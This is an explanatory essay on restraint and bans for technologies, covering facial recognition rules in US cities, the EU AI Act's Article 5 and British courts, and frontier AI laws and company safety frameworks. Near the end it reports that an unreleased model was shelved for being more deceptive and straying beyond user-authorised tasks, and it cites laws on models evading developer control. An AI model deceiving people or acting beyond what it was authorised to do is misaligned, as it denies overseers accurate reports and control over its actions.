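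The most discussed form of geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme could cost about $2.25 billion a year in its first fifteen years, far less than the damage climate change may do. No treaty comprehensively bans it, but Harvard researchers called off a 2021 balloon flight in Sweden that was meant only to test equipment, after Indigenous Sámi representatives and environmental groups objected. The potential benefit is large but very uncertain, since the particles could alter rainfall, and stopping suddenly would bring rapid warming.

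Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that the closures that followed the accident cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants replaced much of the lost power and their pollution killed people. On those figures, Germany kept to the ban even though it was costly and the substitute was more harmful than nuclear power.

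In a human challenge trial, doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease naturally. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Peter Smith and Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who criticised gain-of-function research, proposed such trials for COVID-19 vaccines. Britain began the first COVID-19 challenge study a year later, when vaccines were already in use. By official counts, the disease was killing more than 300,000 people a month by the end of 2020, so having a vaccine even a few weeks sooner could have mattered. It is unclear how much time the trials would have saved, because scientists first had to prepare a suitable virus and find a safe dose.

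People can therefore forgo large benefits for years, sometimes without any legal ban, which counts against the idea that every valuable technology is bound to spread. But AI Impacts looked specifically for examples of restraint, so its cases cannot show how common restraint is. The German example also shows that an effective ban can be a mistake.

### Whether treaties change what states do

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), which collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, while those on human rights, the environment, security, the conduct of war and the sea mostly did not.

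Hoffman and colleagues also compared how the treaties were written and found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under negotiators' control that showed potential to improve the less successful kinds of treaty. The Montreal Protocol, with its trade restrictions, fits this finding.

Countries have apparently complied with the laser protocol without inspectors, but armies had little wish to use blinding lasers anyway. Enforcement matters more when a government would gain by cheating, and the major military powers appear to think they would gain by breaking a ban on autonomous weapons.

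An average over so many subjects is a poor forecast for any one treaty. Many such studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not. This method can understate a treaty's effect by missing its influence on outsiders, and it can overstate the effect because governments tend to join treaties they already meant to obey. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a signature as proof that a ban works. If states adopt an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2028 without any means of enforcement, it will probably do little to restrain the countries that most want the weapons.

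## Facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, from 2019

A city can ban its own police from using a technology without getting rival governments to agree, and it can check its own records for violations. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. About two dozen cities and counties followed, and the European Union later banned several uses across its member states. Britain has instead let its police scan crowds with the technology while courts and officials worked out the rules.

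### Three ways to use a face

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for another face. It reports a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold set by the operator. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

Verification compares one face with one record, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. In a retrospective search, police take a face from recorded footage, such as a shop's video of a thief, and compare it with a database of photographs. Live facial recognition scans the faces of everyone who walks past a camera and compares them with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Retrospective and live searches are both forms of remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a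 database.

Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons (an invented figure). Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, so a stranger will almost never get in. Searching for one suspect among 10 million photographs produces about ten false matches. Scanning 10,000 pedestrians against a watchlist of 1,000 also takes 10 million comparisons and produces about ten false matches.

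An officer who gets a false alert in the street can immediately ask the person for identification, but someone wrongly matched by a database search may live hundreds of miles from the crime and learn about the match only when police come to arrest them.

### The American city bans

San Francisco's supervisors approved the ban by 8 votes to 1, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019). The dissenter, Catherine Stefani, thought the amendments left her questions about public safety unanswered. The review that led to the ban grew out of the false arrest of Denise Green, after a number-plate reader mistook her car for a stolen one, according to Mehrotra's *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (2019).

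The ordinance set up a permit-and-mitigate regime for most surveillance technology but banned facial recognition. Departments may use number-plate readers, cameras and other surveillance tools if the supervisors approve a written policy, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* requires an annual audit. According to *Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance & Facial Recognition Ban*, Supervisor Peskin's fact sheet on the proposal, no department could obtain, access or use facial recognition.

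The supervisors' stated reason was that facial recognition's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits", as quoted in Security Magazine's *San Francisco May Ban the Use of Facial Recognition*. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the software misidentified women and people of colour more often, but argued that fixing this would not be enough because police could soon use it to track people in real time. Greater accuracy reduces misidentification but makes real-time tracking more harmful.

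The ban on departments obtaining the technology turned out to be too broad, because it covered the iPhones that city employees carried, which unlock by recognising a face. In December 2019 the supervisors amended the ordinance so that staff could keep the phones if they did not use that feature.

When San Francisco voted, the ACLU of Northern California noted that Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, were already considering bans. All three passed them that year, and Boston and Minneapolis followed. Most of these laws bind only city staff, but Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. Vermont stopped police use statewide in 2020, and Maine restricted it to serious crimes and a few other purposes in 2021.

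Some governments soon relaxed their bans. From July 2021, Virginia forbade local police to use facial recognition unless the legislature authorised it. The legislature did so the next year, on condition that the software scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in murders, the city council let police request searches when investigating violent crimes.

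Police have also got round the bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times since the ban, without getting a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, had received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times. The known cases are few, but officers have little reason to record their own violations.

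New Orleans's 2022 rules allowed facial recognition searches for particular suspects but not live scanning. The Post found in 2025 that a private charity, Project NOLA, had been running more than 200 cameras with facial recognition and sending live alerts to officers' phones for about two years. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

A city also cannot regulate federal agents. Since 2025 immigration officers have used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face with government databases. In January 2026 they were using facial recognition in Minneapolis, where the city's own police are not allowed to use it.

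### The ten practices in Article 5

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk, and its Article 5 lists practices that it bans outright. The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Legislators added two more bans in July 2026. The amended text, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the following:

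| Practice | What Article 5 forbids | What it leaves lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Ordinary persuasion |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour by exploiting age, disability or poverty, with the same likelihood of harm | Systems unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | Scores based on behaviour or personality that lead to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Fair scoring within one context, such as credit |
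| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend from profiling or personality alone | Helping a person assess facts linked to a crime |
| Face scraping | Building face databases by untargeted collection from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and other settings |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality from a person's body | Labelling lawfully acquired data |
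| Live identification | Police use in public places | Three purposes, with authorisation |
| Intimate images | Realistic sexual or nude images of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Images made with consent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Generating or altering it | Narrow defences in national law |

The four bans at the top do not depend on biometric data, and all four have conditions. For example, a police program that predicts burglaries by neighbourhood generally falls outside the crime prediction ban because it does not assess individuals.

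The ban on face scraping has no exemption for good purposes. Its obvious target is Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold searches of them to police. European regulators had already ruled Clearview's practices illegal under data protection law, and the Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. The new ban does not by itself solve the problem of collecting fines from a company abroad.

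The Act's ban on emotion recognition depends on the setting. A company may not analyse its call-centre workers' voices for signs of anger, but Article 5 does not stop it from analysing its customers'. The preamble explains that the science is unreliable and that employers and teachers have power over the people they would be judging. An employee can hardly refuse, but customers may not know that the company is analysing their voices, so they are not obviously better placed to object.

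Biometric categorisation would include using a camera to sort pedestrians by apparent religion. The exemption for labelling data lets a developer sort photographs by skin colour to check whether its software works equally well for everyone. Removing that exemption would make it harder to find the bias that critics complain about.

These bans target practices rather than whole technologies, as the Future of Privacy Forum emphasises. The ban on live identification is the narrowest because it covers only use, and only by or for law enforcement, while the others also cover selling a system. A company may therefore sell live facial recognition in Europe, and data protection law, not Article 5, determines whether a supermarket may install it. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes.

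Two days after the first bans took effect, the European Commission published its interpretation of them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines, which run to more than 130 pages, do not bind courts. They also apply the bans to systems built on general-purpose models, whose makers have separate duties under the Act.

A year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum found no announced enforcement action. Responsibility for enforcement is spread across regulators. Ireland's draft law, for example, divided it among the central bank, the workplace regulator, the media regulator and the data protection authority. The lack of cases could mean that companies complied or that nobody was checking for violations.

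### A live search for a missing child

Suppose a nine-year-old disappears from a railway station somewhere in the EU, and the police want cameras at nearby stations to look for her face. Article 5 takes them through these steps:

1. **Purpose.** Searching for a missing person is allowed, as is searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Police may also act to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.
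2. **National law.** The country must have passed its own law permitting this use. If it has not, the police cannot switch the system on, however urgent the case.
3. **Impact assessment.** The police must have assessed how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database. In an emergency they can register it afterwards, but the Act has no such exception for the assessment, so a sensible force would write one in advance.
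4. **Authorisation.** A judge or independent authority must find the search necessary and proportionate, weighing the danger to the girl against the effect on everyone the cameras scan. The order must limit the time, the area and the people sought. It might allow six stations for two days, with only her face on the watchlist.
5. **Urgency.** The police can start at once if they ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.
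6. **A match.** The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They cannot take a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, on the basis of a match alone.
7. **Reporting.** The police must notify two regulators, which report each year to the Commission.

This is a strict licence that police must obtain for each use within the permitted purposes, and a ban on use for any other purpose. A force that wanted to catch shoplifters could not get permission even by proving that its software never made a mistake, whereas a drug company can use good evidence to win an exception to the general ban on unapproved medicines. In a country that passes no law of its own, the ban has no exemptions.

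### Searches of recorded footage

If the same police record the station's passengers and search the footage the next day, Article 5 does not apply. The Act classes this as "high-risk" and allows it under safeguards. To prevent evasion, it counts a search as live even if there is a short delay between filming and matching, but it does not define "short".

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendance was a petty offence, far less serious than the crimes for which the Act allows live searches. Critics argued that the law violated Article 5. But Hungarian police send still pictures to a forensic institute for matching, so it was disputed whether the searches were live and therefore covered by Article 5's ban.

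The safeguards for searches of recorded footage are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, and those for biometric identification now begin on 2 December 2027. From then on, police searching footage for a particular suspect will need authorisation within 48 hours. They will not need it to first identify an unknown suspect if they have objective facts linking the person in the picture to the crime.

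The known wrongful arrests in the United States came from identifying unknown suspects in this way. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours, because software had matched his old driving licence photograph with a blurry image of a shoplifter. The Washington Post had counted at least eight such arrests by January 2025. In most of them, police could have ruled the person out with basic work such as checking an alibi.

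Live scanning threatens everyone's ability to walk through a city unidentified, which a single search does not. But police who keep enough footage can reconstruct a person's walk later, so the legal distinction between live and recorded searches is clearer than the difference in harm.

### The 2026 ban on apps that make nude images

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image of them. By early 2026 the problem had spread to general-purpose tools. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators into sexualised images, such as those made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

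EU governments were then negotiating amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. Finland warned that adding new bans would complicate the process and reduce predictability, according to comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators still added new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

The drafters could not ban every system able to make such images, because that would include most good image generators. For providers, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) separates two cases:

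- A system whose intended purpose is to make such images without consent, or to make child sexual abuse material, is illegal.
- A system for general use is illegal only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against them. The safeguards could include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering what it produces.

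So the amendment bans one kind of product and permits the other with required mitigations, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons but lets factories make phosgene. An app designed to make nude images of real adults can also stay on the market if it reliably collects their consent, but consent makes no difference for material involving children.

Users break the rule only if they make such an image deliberately, but then they break it even if the system is well protected. The ban excludes cartoons and clothing try-on tools that expose nothing, and it lets doctors create images of an unconscious patient's body for treatment.

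The biggest gap is private use. The AI Act does not cover purely personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager at home who uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image is outside Article 5, though other laws may apply. The company that supplied the app is still covered. If the teenager instead uses a free model whose safeguards somebody has already removed, there may be no company that regulators can act against. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the new bans until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

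### How Britain came to permit live scanning

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times at public events between 2017 and 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a campaigner who had twice been near the cameras in Cardiff, sued with support from the civil liberties group Liberty.

The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) describes a partial victory for Bridges. The judges held that the police had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. They also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that it had not properly checked whether the software was biased. But the court accepted that the scanning was proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor.

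Under that reasoning, police could continue if they wrote better rules. Liberty wanted a ban, but London's Metropolitan Police had already begun regular use in 2020. In September 2024 the Met adopted a policy that allows live scanning in three situations: at crime hotspots and places where people have gone missing, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present.

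Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people at risk of violence, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy. In February 2024, before the policy existed, the Met's system had matched Thompson with a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The officers were there to correct the software's mistakes, but Thompson had some trouble persuading them that it had made one.

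The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026, finding that the policy constrained officers enough to prevent arbitrary decisions (High Court of Justice, *Press Summary*, 2026). Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge was narrow and left significant questions unanswered. The claimants had not argued, for instance, that the policy was disproportionate. The claimants plan to appeal (Starkey, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, 2026).

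The Met has moved from vans to fixed sites. For six months it used cameras mounted on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met planned to put cameras in the West End by the end of the year. The Croydon scheme would almost certainly be illegal in the EU, where police need outside authorisation and a specific target.

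In November 2026 the government promised a dedicated law, described in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police could use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. They would have to test it independently for bias, and a new watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he noted that it did not explain how to measure necessity and proportionality, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. As of mid-November the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

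### Whether safeguards can contain the technology

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018) that governments should ban facial recognition completely. People cannot easily hide or change their faces. Cameras are already widespread, and governments hold photographs of most adults, so an agency that wants to watch more people mainly needs new software. Hartzog and Selinger expect any permitted use to make the technology cheaper and more familiar, until officials relax the original limits. In the first section's terms, they think m, the share of harm that safeguards remove, will shrink over time.

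Supporters of regulated use reply that the technology finds dangerous people and that rules can correct its faults. They have a good case on accuracy. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, but the best algorithms showed much smaller differences. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2023. With a watchlist of 10,000 and the recommended match threshold, the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, with no significant difference between ethnic groups. At looser thresholds, it made more mistakes with Black people than with others.

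The Met counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten people were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, and the share who were Black depends partly on where police put the cameras, but the result is a good reason to keep checking. The Met's figures also cannot show how many wanted people walked past undetected.

Searches of recorded images have a worse record. Tests that the Home Office published in December 2025 found that, at one setting, the software British police used for these searches produced false matches for 0.04% of white faces, 4% of Asian faces and 5.5% of Black faces. The Home Office says that a new algorithm without this bias will be available next year. These problems do not require a ban. Better software will help, and so will a rule against arresting someone on the basis of a match alone, like the one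 Detroit accepted in 2024 when it settled Williams's lawsuit.

The evidence that the technology reduces crime is weaker. The Met reported 10.5% less crime in the Croydon pilot area than in the previous year, but without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much the cameras contributed. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied 268 American cities and found less homicide and serious violence where police used facial recognition. An earlier study by several of the same researchers linked police use of the technology to a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates. Neither result is conclusive, because cities that buy the software may differ from others in other ways.

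A correct match can also be of little use. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The software had also correctly identified the other 79, but police found no reason to arrest them. Some people may think sex offenders should expect such checks, but the same system would work just as well on registered members of a political party.

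This is the harm that Hartzog and Selinger care about most, and accuracy tests do not measure it. British experience gives their prediction some support. The Met scanned about six times as many faces in one year as South Wales Police did in its two-year pilot. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Met could not indefinitely keep photographs of people it had arrested but never convicted, yet years later police databases still held many such photographs.

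But limits do not always erode. After a European court ruled against Britain in 2008, Parliament changed the law and the authorities deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles, mostly of people with no conviction. This may be because Parliament set firm deletion rules for DNA, while police largely wrote their own rules for photographs. If so, statutory limits, with an outside body authorising each use, are much more likely to last than the Met's policy, which the Met can rewrite.

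The case for banning live scanning is therefore strongest where police set their own limits, and weaker where a judge must approve each search. Hartzog and Selinger also warned that governments should act before the technology became too entrenched. The British government, however, has spent £11 million to triple the number of police vans with live facial recognition before Parliament has seen the bill that would govern them.

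## Frontier AI under rules that permit with safeguards, 2023 to 2026

Article 5 of the AI Act bans ten practices, but building a very capable AI model is not one of them. The Act lets any company train and sell such a model if it manages the risks, and the first American laws on frontier AI do the same. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, but no legislature ordered a pause. That October President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

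### Who the laws cover

Developers cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, but they can estimate how much computation the training will use. Lawmakers therefore decide which models to regulate mainly by a compute threshold. The AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

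As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every word fragment the model processes. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion word fragments needs about 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations. It would fall under the European rules but not the American ones. With ten times as much data, it would fall under all three laws.

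The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to calculate but only a rough guide to danger, because engineers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing "systemic risk", meaning that its effects on safety, rights or society could spread across the EU. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

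### The European duties

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties come on top of those for all general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

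A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out procedures for meeting the duties. A company that signs it must decide in advance how much risk it will accept from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must not release a model that exceeds those limits. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

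The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or recall it. The Act therefore lets the Commission ban an individual model, but a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing one, unlike a drug company, which needs the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

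### California and New York drop the release ban

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. In September 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, which has no such ban on releasing models.

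Most of SB 53's duties fall on developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and have annual revenue over $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

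When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessment. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the company's duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on release and brought the bill close to California's law.

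| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Size of company | Any | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
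| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Rule against releasing a dangerous model | The Commission can restrict or recall it | None | Yes | None |
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | Never took effect | January 2027 |

Suppose a company's tests show that a new model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, and that its filters miss one dangerous request in twenty. The bill that New York's legislature passed could have made it illegal to release the model because of this remaining risk. The final text instead requires the company to disclose its assessment and follow its own framework, so the company may release the model if its framework allows that failure rate.

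"Unreasonable risk" is vague, so a developer could not have been sure in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. American regulators have applied the same phrase to lawnmowers and industrial chemicals since the 1970s, so vagueness alone is a weak reason to drop it. But those regulators have decades of injury records, and nobody has a comparable record for frontier models.

### Company frameworks as private permits

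SB 53 builds on a practice that companies started themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy committing it to stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

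These frameworks resemble conditional permits that a company issues to itself. Each sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse and theft in place before release. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. A model that could help an expert create a dangerous new type of pathogen would reach the "Critical" threshold, which requires safeguards even during development.

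In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having reached the High threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but could not rule it out. Such an ability might have justified a ban, but OpenAI released the system with added safeguards, training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using automated monitors.

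A private permit is weak because the company can rewrite it, as the Metropolitan Police can rewrite its policy on face scanning. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that stopping alone would not help if competitors continued. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

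AI companies sometimes hold back a model because it fails their own standards. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision is good evidence that internal standards can stop a valuable product, but weaker evidence that they reliably do, because outsiders rarely learn when a company has released a model despite doubts.

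### Narrow AI bans

Lawmakers have also banned particular AI tools and uses outside Article 5. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. The offence covers tools "made or adapted" for that purpose, so an ordinary image generator is not illegal just because someone could misuse it. The government also provided for authorised testers to check whether general models can produce such images, because testing without authorisation could break the law.

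Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling appointments.

Limits on AI in nuclear launch decisions are weaker in form. The US defence act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither provides for inspectors or penalties. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying federal money for any autonomous launch system, but Congress did not pass it.

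These restrictions were easier to accept because they prohibit little that is useful. A tool made to produce child abuse images has no legitimate use, and the images were already illegal. Human therapists and launch officers already do the jobs that the other two rules reserve for people. The nuclear limit does have a drawback. Two American defence analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system to retaliate, because faster missiles leave a president little time to decide. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has a strong interest in preventing a software error from starting a war.

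A frontier model's harmful uses are much harder to separate from its legitimate ones. The same knowledge of biology helps a student, a vaccine developer and a poisoner, and one company may sell the same model to all three. Banning the model would take it from everyone, which helps explain why the stronger proposals of 2026 were mostly for better permitting rules rather than a ban.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

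In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 29 September, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

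Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California uses the same figures, but to determine what a company must assess and disclose rather than when the government may stop a model.

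Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and notify the department of any imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

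Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both require outside evaluation, but evaluators under Anthropic's draft would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also criticises the court procedure. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

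This would put the government in much the same position as the EPA in the asbestos case, where the court struck down most of the ban for lack of proof. The word "imminent" could be an even greater obstacle. If an amateur could learn from a model how to make a pathogen, and nobody had yet tried, the danger would be serious but not obviously imminent.

Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could make stronger rules. This is an odd choice for Anthropic, because Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions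 move far too slowly for AI.

Without a court involved, officials could use the power to block models to punish a company they disliked, and the Trump administration had already clashed with Anthropic. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. But Congress could guard against abuse by letting a company appeal after a regulator blocks its model, rather than making the regulator win in court first. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research. Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the wording.

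### Amodei's November plan

Amodei proposed a much stronger system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). Stanton (2026) describes its five parts in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

1. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
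2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.
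5. Further rules would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The plan addresses several objections to the October draft. Evaluators would need a licence, the government could act before a model's release, and its decisions would follow a set administrative procedure, which Amodei offers as protection against arbitrary decisions by officials. He also wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. The power to block training matters most for a model that, before it is sold, might escape control or help build its successor.

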